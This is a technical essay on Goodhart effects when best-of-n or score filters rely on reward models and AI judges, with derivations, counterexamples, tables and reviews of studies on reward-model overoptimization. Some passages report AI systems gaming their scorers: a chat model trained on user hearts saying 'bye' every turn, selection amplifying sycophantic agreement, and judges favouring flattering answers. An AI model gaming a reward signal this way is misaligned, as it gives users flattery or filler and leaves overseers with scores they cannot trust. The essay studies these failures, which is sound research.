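Light tails offer no protection when the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality, V, is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The scorer is therefore unbiased at every level of quality.

An answer can get a very high score t in two ways. Its quality may be t, with relative likelihood exp(−t²/2). Or it may have an ordinary quality v between −1 and 1 and an error of t − v, with relative likelihood exp(−v²/2 − (t − v)²/8). For large t, the second case is far more likely, because exp(−t²/8) shrinks much more slowly than exp(−t²/2). Almost every answer with an extreme score therefore has a quality between −1 and 1.

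Kwa and colleagues give the limit of E[V | S ≥ t] as 0, the midpoint of that range. The calculation appears to give 1 instead. Expanding the exponent,

−v²/2 − (t − v)²/8 = −t²/8 + tv/4 − 5v²/8.

The term −t²/8 is the same for every v, but tv/4 is larger for higher quality, and the difference grows with t. The distribution of quality among the selected answers therefore concentrates at v = 1. This agrees with a general result from Gui and colleagues that selection at extreme scores depends first on the spread of the error and, among answers with equal spread, favors higher quality.

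Removing the error from the best and worst answers makes the scorer more accurate, but it also caps the expected quality of the highest-scored answers at 1. If the error had a variance of 4 at every level of quality, Theorem 6 would apply and expected quality would grow without limit as the score rises. With the error removed, expected quality approaches 1 so slowly that the limit hardly matters. At a score of 40, which takes an error of about 20 standard deviations, it is still only 0.89.

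The results at realistic thresholds are more worrying. The table shows how far the average quality of the kept answers exceeds the pool's, in standard deviations of quality. It compares the counterexample with normal, independent error that has the same correlation with quality, and with the power-law model at r = 0.9.

| Share kept | Normal error, r = 0.52 | Counterexample, r = 0.52 | Power-law error, r = 0.9 |
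|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| Tenth | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| Hundredth | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Thousandth | 1.74 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

In the counterexample, tightening the filter from the top third to the top tenth loses a third of the gain. The two scorers with r = 0.52 have the same overall accuracy by the usual measure, but stricter selection increases the gain with one and reduces it with the other.

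Dependence isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied quality and error that are jointly normal with covariance c. If a is the variance of quality and b the variance of the error, the expected quality of outputs scoring above a high threshold t is approximately

t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This keeps rising with t as long as quality varies more than the error. If the error varies more, a strongly negative covariance can make a + c negative, and selection then lowers quality. Such a scorer would be easy to notice, because its scores would be negatively correlated with quality over the whole pool.

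The result is very different when the error is heavy-tailed and the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality has an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and stricter selection drives expected quality to 0. In a worse case constructed by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, expected quality falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, because its tail is heavier for worse outputs.

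Such failures don't require heavy tails either. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that correct and incorrect answers both have normal scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones have a wider spread, the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

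n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the problem appears at an n of about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it appears at an n of about 3,000. A modest difference in spread therefore determines whether the problem appears at ordinary values of n.

Pairwise agreement may not reveal that best-of-n will eventually choose worse answers as n grows. Gui and colleagues simulated normally distributed errors that were largest for the worst answers. In one case where best-of-n eventually declined, the scorer ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

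### Whether a scorer's mistakes resemble noise

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that independent noise is the wrong model of a proxy's error. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar cases, and elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or even opposed to it. For example, an expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may fail completely on one written to manipulate the reader.

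The post concedes that quality and error will not be independent. It expects more ambitious plans to vary more in value and to be harder to evaluate, although it notes that some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. Kwa and colleagues also write that independence seems to fail in practice. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. If error and quality were also independent, this should rule out a decline in true quality, yet earlier experiments had found one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality are dependent, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in the models used for those experiments.

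Given this objection, Theorem 6 can't show that a real scorer is safe just because its errors have light tails. Theorem 5 still shows that rare, very large errors are enough to cancel the benefit of selection, even if they are unrelated to quality.

### Measurements of real scorers

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models in 2024, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on generated text were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only sequences with modest scores, and Llama would almost never produce them.

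These measurements are of S rather than X. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, and they can't be used to infer dependence. A tail's shape is also difficult to estimate, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for diagnosing false positives. Gui and colleagues proved that no finite pool can rule out a later decline, because a defect found in only a small enough share of the outputs has almost no effect until n is very large.

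A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't have heavy-tailed errors if true quality is on the same scale, since no error can exceed 9 points. The errors can't be fully independent of true quality, though, because the judge can't overrate an answer that deserves a 10. Scores can also saturate. If the judge gives a 10 to a fifth of all answers, a filter for the top tenth has to choose among them at random, and the answers it keeps are no better on average than the top fifth. The term "heavy tail" can cause confusion here, because *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses it for saturation rather than for a few enormous scores. The paper scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum.

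### What the theorems imply for the top tenth

Both theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, but a filter that keeps the top tenth of outputs has a fixed threshold. Such a filter can still be useful when errors are heavy-tailed, as the power-law column in the table shows, and this doesn't contradict Theorem 5. Theorem 6 doesn't imply that every increase in the threshold up to that fixed value helps.

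When errors are rare, their frequency limits the damage they can do. Suppose the scorer gives absurdly high scores to one answer in 1,000. These answers can make up at most 1 percent of the top tenth, but they can make up 10 percent of the top hundredth and all of the top thousandth. In best-of-16, at most 1.6 percent of batches contain such an answer. Errors that affect a large part of the pool have no such limit. In the counterexample, about two thirds of the answers have some error, and the damage is already visible in the top tenth.

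A curator with a labeled sample can therefore learn more by measuring quality near the cutoff than by estimating the shape of the tail. Gui and colleagues did this with a public dataset from 2024 that has 32 answers to each prompt. For 13 reward models on five tasks, they compared the accuracy of the top-scored eighth of answers with the average for the same prompt. The top eighth was more accurate in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a test of short programs. There, the program that the reward model Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one chosen at random.

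## When the highest scores fall outside the scorer's competence

On MBPP+, the programs Starling-7B scored highest were worse than randomly picked ones. Scoring errors independent of program quality can't explain this, so the errors must have been related to quality. The extremal effect is one possible cause of such failures.

### Two ways for the relation to break

In the extremal effect that Manheim and Garrabrant define, selecting for extreme values of the proxy leads to a region where the proxy relates to the goal differently than in the ordinary region where people observed the relation. Here, E[V | S] follows some curve over the outputs that people have checked, but selection reaches scores where extending that curve gives the wrong value. This does not happen with independent normal error, because the shrinkage formula holds at every score.

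One of the two causes Manheim and Garrabrant describe is model insufficiency, in which the goal depends on an output's features in the same way everywhere, but the proxy captures only a simplified version of that relationship. Their example is a low-degree polynomial fitted to data in which the higher-order terms are small. Selecting for high fitted values leads outside the observed range, where those terms grow.

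In a change of regime, the relation between the proxy M and the goal G changes beyond some point. In a simple model, G equals M + x when M is at most a, and M + y when M exceeds a. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so measured speed no longer predicts damage in the same way.

Model insufficiency and regime change can both affect a scorer that has learned to prefer longer answers about ibuprofen because they cover more of the risks. If readers gradually lose patience as answers get longer, quality follows a smooth curve, and a scorer that learned a straight line has an insufficient model. If the app that displays the answers cuts them off after 300 words, removing the final warning, the regime changes there. A more flexible scorer could in principle detect the smooth curve from ordinary answers, but no number of answers shorter than 300 words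 would reveal the cutoff.

### A scorer that rewards length at a constant rate

Suppose the revisions of the ibuprofen draft have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Let x be a revision's length in standard deviations from the mean, and let the pharmacist's mark depend only on length:

V = 6.25 + x − x²/4.

Quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls. The scorer has learned a straight line, S = 6 + x, so every additional 50 words adds a point to the score.

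| Length in words | Score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 200 | 6 | 6.25 | −0.25 |
| 250 | 7 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 300 | 8 | 7.25 | +0.75 |
| 350 | 9 | 7.00 | +2.00 |
| 400 | 10 | 6.25 | +3.75 |

No other straight line fits this pool better. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with length, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.94. The scorer ranks 99.8 percent of random pairs correctly, because it misranks a pair only when the two lengths total more than 600 words.

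A filter that keeps only outputs whose length is more than z standard deviations above the mean has a true gain of κ(1 − z/4), where κ is the selection strength. The score overstates this gain by κz/4.

| Share kept | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Half | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| Tenth | 7.75 | 7.19 |
| Twentieth | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Hundredth | 8.67 | 7.12 |
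| Thousandth | 9.37 | 6.77 |

Stricter selection starts to lower average quality at about the top 5% of outputs. In the top 1%, scores are too high by 1.55 points on average. A curator would miss this error by fitting a line to the whole pool, where an extra point of score goes with exactly one extra point of quality, or by checking the top half, where the average score equals the average quality.

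The result depends on where quality peaks. If it peaked at 275 words instead of 300, the turning point would be near the top seventh, and the top thousandth would be slightly worse than the pool average. The scorer would still rank 98 percent of pairs correctly.

### The general argument, premise by premise

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this reasoning to best-of-n. The argument has three premises:

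1. The scorer learned from ordinary outputs and is reasonably accurate on them.
2. Its highest scores go to unusual outputs.
3. Its errors on those outputs are systematic and upward.

If all three are true, stricter selection collects more and more overrated outputs. The evidence for them is uneven.

The first premise is plausible for trained preference models (reward models). In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that such a model can only approximate human values because its training data are limited. Its errors grow as the outputs move away from those data. The premise is less clear for a general language model acting as judge, which was trained on far more varied text.

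Training a scorer on better answers doesn't necessarily widen its competence. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for medical questions and used each to train a language model. The language model scored 0.280 on HealthBench, a benchmark with expert grading criteria, when the reward model had learned from a much stronger model's answers, and 0.304 when it had learned from the language model's own answers. Combining both kinds of answers raised the win rate with an AI judge from 26.8 to 30.7 percent but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's answers taught the scorer to reward superficial features that AI judges also reward.

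The second premise requires top-scored outputs to differ from the others in kind, not just in having rare scores. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. They treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. With answers from Llama-3.2-3B to grade-school math problems, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. Subtracting the prediction error from the score raised accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1 percent. Ignoring the score and choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error gave 80.3 percent, so many of the original top-scored answers must have been both unusual and wrong.

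One of these winners was an overrated answer to a question in which Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does four times as much as David. The answer uses numbered steps, but halves David's amount instead of Sarah's and gets 50 pounds instead of 100. It also omits the final line that the instructions asked for. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 answers, but it fell to 996th after the penalty for being unusual. The detector may have reacted mainly to the missing line, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting. The reward model was also small and dated from 2023, and an n of 512 is much larger than most curators use.

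Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found a similar pattern across four language models and 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the scorer were strong outliers in the internal representation of their own reward model. However, those answers came from reinforcement learning, which changes the generator and can produce outputs that selection would never have found.

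The third premise is stronger than the argument needs. If the scorer underrates some unusual outputs and overrates others, selection discards the underrated ones and keeps the overrated ones, so the argument only requires that the scorer overrate one type of unusual output.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared scorers' preferences with people's. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People compared 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. The scorers disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of comparisons overall, and reward models disagreed on more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. Reward models disagreed with people least about lists,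 on about 15 percent of comparisons, because people like lists too. AI judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

These errors are systematic, because one can predict them from a visible feature of the answer. But Bharadwaj and colleagues deliberately exaggerated these features, so their results don't show how often such answers are selected in practice.

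An ordinary regularity can mislead a scorer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users will react to a message with a heart. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training a chat model to earn hearts raised the share of its messages containing "bye" from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and in one conversation it said "bye" every turn. This example also comes from reinforcement learning rather than selection.

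Some biases of this kind are not extremal. According to *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the medical answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with safety-critical criteria for both short and long case descriptions. A curator could find such a bias by checking ordinary outputs. An extremal effect is harder to catch because the relation between score and quality looks sound in those outputs.

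An extreme score alone doesn't mean that the scorer has failed. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition math problems and gave the same answers to reward models in different formats. They then measured the accuracy of the top-scored answer among n. When the models were given both question and answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount as n rose to 256. When the Tulu reward model was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by six percentage points. Hiding the question but keeping the usual conversation format made the decline small and statistically insignificant, so the unfamiliar format seems to have contributed to the failure.

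### How far best-of-16 can reach

Best-of-n can return only what the generator already produces. It multiplies an output's likelihood by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of outputs that score lower, so it can't make any output more than n times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. With best-of-16, a type of answer that makes up 1 percent of the generator's outputs can make up at most 16 percent of the winners.

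This is a serious objection to the extremal argument at ordinary values of n. Suppose the scorer was trained on 50,000 answers from the same generator. With best-of-16 selection, any type of answer that accounts for 16 percent of the winners must make up at least 1 percent of the generator's output, so the training data would include at least about 500 examples of it. In the length example, the average best-of-16 winner has 288 words, and about one revision in 26 is at least that long. The training data would include more than 1,900 revisions of that length, so it is hard to describe them as outside the range the scorer was trained on.

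Gui and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from a scorer's defects among its top-scored outputs. If two scorers' average quality at each score rank differs only in the top share δ of outputs, the quality of their best-of-n winners can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full range of quality. If they differ only in the top 1 percent, the limit is 15 percent of that range at n = 16 and 47 percent at n = 64.

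The objection is weaker when the scorer was trained on a different generator's outputs. A curator who downloads a public reward model can't assume that its training data contain many answers like the ones it will score. Even with the same generator, examples of a mistake in the training data don't guarantee that training corrects it.

### A rare type of answer can win often

If overrated answers make up 1 percent of the pool, about 2 percent of random pairs contain one. A scorer that misjudged every such pair would lose at most two percentage points of pairwise agreement, the usual measure of accuracy. Correcting the mistake would therefore improve that measure only slightly, and training might not correct it.

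The same 1 percent can be common among the top-scored outputs. Suppose the scores of ordinary revisions have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and h is 0.5 as before. Another 1 percent of revisions flatter the user in every paragraph. Their scores have a mean of 9 and the same standard deviation, but each deserves a 5.

| Share kept | Overrated answers among those kept | Average true quality | Average without overrated answers |
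|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2% | 6.37 | 6.40 |
| Tenth | 10% | 6.72 | 6.88 |
| Fiftieth | 39% | 6.41 | 7.21 |
| Hundredth | 63% | 5.93 | 7.33 |

Most of the overrated 1 percent of the pool scores in the top 2 percent, where it makes up a large share of the selected outputs. Tightening the filter from the top 10 percent to the top 2 percent loses over 40 percent of the gain, and selecting only the top 1 percent gives worse results than a random sample.

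In best-of-16, the overrated type supplies about 13 percent of the winners, close to the limit of 16 percent. Average quality is about 6.6 instead of 6.9, so selection still helps. In best-of-64, the overrated type supplies about 37 percent of the winners, and average quality drops to about 6.4. The objection is right that a small n limits the damage, but the limit rises in proportion to n.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a type becomes more common among winners exactly when the average of uⁿ⁻¹ is higher for that type than for the other outputs. In the flattery example with n = 16, the average is 0.81 for the flattering answers and 1/16 for the whole pool, so the flattering answers' share grows by a factor of 13.

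Shapira and colleagues tested the condition's prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-n with a standard model made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Selection can therefore reduce agreement with users' mistakes on average while increasing it on a large minority of questions.

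A trial with few candidates (small n) is a poor predictor of what happens at large n. Yano and colleagues show that when answers are simply right or wrong, going from one candidate to two improves accuracy whenever the scorer prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one more than half the time, even if incorrect answers get the top score at large n.

### Accuracy among the best answers

Zhang and colleagues use a theorem and an experiment to show that accuracy on the best answers matters most. The theorem concerns reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty. In the ideal solution, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the generator's probability times exp(S/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimization.

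The theorem assumes that quality is uniform between 0 and 1, like a percentile rank, and that the score is a function f of quality with the same uniform distribution. So f can rearrange the ranking but not change the spread of scores. The KL divergence is then the same for every f, and expected quality is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u)·exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)].

Here f⁻¹(u) is the quality of the answer with score rank u. Its weight, exp(u/β), increases with rank, so scoring errors near the top have the most effect. In best-of-n, the corresponding weight is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and half of best-of-16 winners come from the top 4.2 percent of scores.

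The theorem assumes that the score depends only on quality, so it excludes random error and scorers that rate equally good answers differently because one is longer. This restriction isn't a serious problem for the conclusion, because the formula still holds if f⁻¹(u) stands for the average quality of answers at rank u.

Zhang and colleagues calculated what happens when a scorer reverses the order of only the best answers, or only the worst. When it reversed the best answers, performance looked acceptable at small KL divergence but collapsed as optimization increased. A scorer that ranked only the top tenth correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

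When a scorer ranks the top answers in reverse order, the harm depends heavily on what share of the answers is reversed. With the best-of-16 weights, a perfect scorer's winner is on average at the 94th percentile of quality. Reversing the top tenth lowers this only to the 92nd, because every answer in the top tenth is good. Reversing the top half lowers it to the 56th, while reversing the bottom tenth has no measurable effect. Confusing excellent answers with very good ones therefore does little harm compared with placing bad answers among the excellent ones, as in the flattery example.

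In the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini applied it. Zhang and colleagues then checked how often the answer with the higher rubric score was also the one GPT-4.1 preferred in a direct comparison. With ties counted as wrong, accuracy was 66.2 percent on pairs of lower-quality answers from Qwen3-8B-Base and 40.3 percent on pairs of higher-quality answers from the more capable Qwen3-8B. The experiment therefore compares answers from two models rather than low-scoring and high-scoring answers from one pool.

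Range restriction could explain part of this gap, because a scorer with the same error has more trouble ranking answers that are closer in quality. Under the normal model, 66.2 percent agreement corresponds to an r of 0.49. If quality varied half as much among the better answers, agreement would fall to 59 percent. If quality hardly varied, agreement would approach 50 percent but not go below it. Range restriction alone could therefore account for at most about 16 of the 26 points, ignoring ties among the lower-quality pairs.

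Ties can account for the rest. If a tie counted as half right, accuracy on the higher-quality pairs would reach 50 percent once 19.4 percent of them were tied. Answers that are close in quality also tie more often on a rubric with few possible scores, so the two explanations overlap. In one medical example, two answers both scored 18 out of 20 because each gave the correct diagnosis and met the same basic criteria. On a refined rubric, whose added criteria included urgent imaging, they scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The original rubric failed to separate two good answers, which is a different problem from overrating a bad one.

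Better rubrics narrowed the gap, so it was partly due to the scorer. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of excellent answers raised accuracy from 40.3 to 49.2 percent on the higher-quality pairs, but only from 66.2 to 68.9 percent on the others. In long training runs on health and finance questions, models trained with the original rubrics improved early and then declined rapidly, while refined rubrics delayed the decline. These runs are better evidence of harmful errors at the top than the accuracy gap, although they too involve reinforcement learning. Accuracy clearly below 50 percent on untied pairs would be more direct evidence of an extremal effect, since neither ties nor a narrow range of quality could produce it.

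## Which effect dominates at typical thresholds

Much of the evidence for harmful errors among top-scored answers comes from reinforcement learning, which can optimize a score much harder than a filter does. Which effect is worse for a curator depends on how strict filters are in practice, and recent papers on training data describe fairly mild filters.

### How strictly curators select

*Marathoner* (2026), a project on long-running agents, had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks under three control programs and kept the 40,820 attempts that passed every unit test. That is 26 percent of all attempts if each program ran each task once. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains weather-reporting models on their own successful attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit on 31.7 percent of its attempts, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0 percent. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an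 open model for math and search, kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 reasoning examples, or 58 percent.

Filters based on a judge or a reward model have similar strictness. For *CacheRL* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, GPT-5 rated 1,527 examples, and 44 percent reached the cutoff of 3 out of 5. In *C2* (2026), a reward model picks the best of eight answers to each prompt for fine-tuning.

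| Pipeline | Rule | Share kept | KL divergence (nats) | Selection strength (normal scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZGCM-1* | Several quality checks | 58% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| *Zephyrus-R1*, larger model | Full credit from a verifier | 55% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| *CacheRL* | At least 3 out of 5 from a judge | 44% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| *Zephyrus-R1*, smaller model | Full credit from a verifier | 32% | 1.15 | 1.12 |
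| *Marathoner* | All unit tests passed | 26% | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| *C2* | Best of 8 | 12.5% | 1.20 | 1.42 |

All six rules have a selection strength between those of best-of-2 and best-of-8. To allow this comparison, the last column is calculated as if the scores were normally distributed, but a pass-or-fail test gives only two scores, 1 and 0. If a share p of the answers passes, the pool's mean score is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the actual selection strength is √((1 − p)/p). For *Marathoner* that is 1.70, rather than the 1.26 in the last column.

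*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) may use a stricter rule. A recommendation model writes eight answers to each of 6,000 prompts, and a program keeps the first answer that puts the item the user actually chose at the top of a valid list. Only 1,940 prompts produced one. Keeping the first acceptable answer is equivalent to discarding all unacceptable ones, so the KL divergence is log(1/p), where p is the chance that an answer passes. If every prompt were equally hard, p would be 4.8 percent and the divergence 3.0 nats. Prompts differ in difficulty, so the true divergence is probably lower.

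This is a small sample, and none of these papers documents the training data of a leading commercial model. Some filters don't rank answers at all. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes rules that remove malformed examples, repetitive reasoning and text containing certain nationalistic phrases. Larger values of n are more common when a system picks an answer to show a user. For that use, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives the rule of thumb that accuracy levels off or falls once n exceeds roughly 64 to 256.

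### Quality at each score percentile

One curve determines how n affects true quality. Let r(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score percentile u, so that r(0.9) is the average quality of outputs that outscore exactly 90 percent of the pool. The winner of best-of-n sits at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which makes its average quality

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Since n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the derivative of uⁿ, integration by parts gives

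f(n) = r(1) − ∫₀¹ r′(u)·uⁿ du.

Subtracting this from the same expression for n + 1 gives the value of one more sample:

f(n + 1) − f(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u)·uⁿ(1 − u) du.

Because the factor uⁿ(1 − u) is never negative, an additional sample can lower average quality only if r falls somewhere, meaning that some outputs are worse on average than outputs with lower scores. Under independent normal error, r always rises, so f does too.

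Gui and colleagues explain the factor by considering when a new sample changes the outcome, which happens only if it beats the current winner. The probability that the current winner is below percentile u is uⁿ, and the probability that the new sample is above it is 1 − u. The product of these probabilities is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which is the 80th percentile for n = 4, the 94th for n = 16 and the 98.5th for n = 64. Whether a 17th sample is worth generating therefore depends mainly on whether quality still rises with score around the 94th percentile.

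In the earlier example of a scorer that rewards length at a constant rate, quality peaks at 300 words, which is the 97.7th percentile of the score. The average quality of the top-scored output peaks when n is just over 30.

The same curve applies to the top-fraction filter. If the filter keeps everything above percentile c, raising c slightly removes outputs of quality r(c). This raises the average quality of the remaining outputs if r(c) is below the average of everything the filter kept, and lowers it if r(c) is above. So a curator can test whether a filter is too strict by comparing the average quality of outputs just above the cutoff with that of everything the filter keeps. In the length example, these two averages are equal when the filter keeps about the top 5 percent.

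To estimate r, a curator needs the true quality of a sample of outputs, sorted by score within each prompt. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or compressing the scorer's scale doesn't change the curve. The top of the curve is the hardest to measure, because a sample of 1,000 marked revisions has only ten in its top 1 percent.

### One turning point or several

Theorem 1 of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) appears to make the search for the best n much easier. According to the theorem, which covers best-of-n and similar rules, if true quality is bounded and nonnegative, f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

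This is not true without a further condition. Take

r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰,

which stays between 0 and 1. Each power of u integrates easily, and the result is

f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100).

Average quality is 0.42 for a single sample and rises to 0.55 at n = 4. It then falls to 0.45 at n = 26 and recovers to 0.92 at n = 1,000, so f changes direction twice. A real scorer would behave this way if it overrated a group of mediocre answers but gave its highest scores to excellent ones. In this example, quality declines from roughly the 77th percentile to the 97th and rises on either side.

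The proof by Khalaf and colleagues fails because it misapplies a theorem of Karlin's. The derivative of f is the average of r(u)·(1/n + log u) over the winners, and the expression in parentheses changes sign once, from negative to positive. The proof then uses Karlin's theorem that averaging a function over this family of distributions can't add sign changes. But the theorem applies only to functions that don't depend on n, and this one does, so the point where it changes sign moves as n varies.

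Gui and colleagues proved a version in which f has no more turning points than r. If r rises and then falls, f has at most one peak, so the curator can stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps. If r turns several times, an early decline in f may reverse later.

Even as stated, the theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" doesn't make a decline inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a decline from the start. They determine the pattern from the slope of r at the lowest and highest percentiles, and this method has the same weakness as the theorem. In the counterexample both slopes are positive, so they would classify it as steady improvement, yet quality falls between n = 4 and n = 26.

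### Measurements with a gold scorer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, is the foundational measurement of how true quality changes with selection. Having people rate enough answers to measure this would have been very expensive, so Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its score the gold score. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, served as the imperfect scorers.

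A model with 1.2 billion parameters generated answers to a broad range of instructions. Gao and colleagues took 100,000 pairs of these answers and labeled the one with the higher gold score in each pair as better. They trained the smaller scorers on 90 percent of these comparisons and tested them on the rest. They then ran best-of-n with each small scorer and recorded the gold scores of the answers it selected. They normalized the gold scores so that the generator's ordinary answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

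With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score of the winners followed

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the scorer. R starts at zero, rises almost in proportion to d and then bends downward, reaching its maximum at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, which is about 6 nats. They then tested it at values of n up to 60,000, or 10 nats, and its predictions were accurate.

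The curve is an average over many questions, and results for single questions are erratic. One example is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, with answers ranked by a 12-million-parameter scorer. With n = 10, the top-scored answer was "a sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a confused answer about a tornado. The scorer gave that answer 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top-scored answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

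Larger scorers had a smaller b, so their curves bent downward less. More training data also helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than a smaller one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

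Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's types. The scorer's own score rose roughly in proportion to d, and faster than ad. They attribute the difference between the two slopes to the regressional effect. They attribute the bd² term mostly to the extremal effect, because the winners become less and less like the answers the scorer trained on.

The evidence for the extremal interpretation is indirect, because the bd² term could also come from heavy-tailed error or from errors that depend on quality among ordinary answers. The fact that b falls as the scorer gets larger is consistent with this interpretation but does not prove it.

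The setup also favors the scorers. They were trained on answers from the same generator whose outputs they later scored, their labels had no random mistakes, and they shared the gold scorer's architecture. Gao and colleagues note that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold scorer and what people want. A downloaded reward model applied to another model's revisions could reach its turning point much sooner.

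### Splitting the shortfall in two

The law makes it possible to compare the sizes of the two effects. Suppose the score gain is proportional to d, and for mild selection the true gain is h times the score gain, as the shrinkage formula requires. The true gain then starts out as ad, so the score gain must be (a/h)d. The gap between score gain and true gain is

(a/h)d − (ad − bd²) = ad(1/h − 1) + bd².

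The first term on the right is the regressional loss and the second the extremal loss. The regressional loss grows in proportion to d, while the extremal loss grows with its square and eventually overtakes it. They are equal at

d = (a/b)(1/h − 1).

The turning point is at a/(2b), so the crossover is at 2(1/h − 1) times that value. For h = 0.5, the crossover is at twice the turning point, so noise accounts for more of the gap at every setting a sensible curator would use. The two points coincide at h = 2/3, and for h = 0.8 the crossover is at half the turning point.

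Gao and colleagues show a and b only in graphs, so the following table uses an invented scorer with a turning point at n = 1,000. The table gives gains and losses in units of a.

| n | d | True gain | Extremal loss | Regressional loss, h = 0.5 | Regressional loss, h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.13 | 0.65 | 1.78 | 0.45 |
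| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 2.43 | 0.61 |

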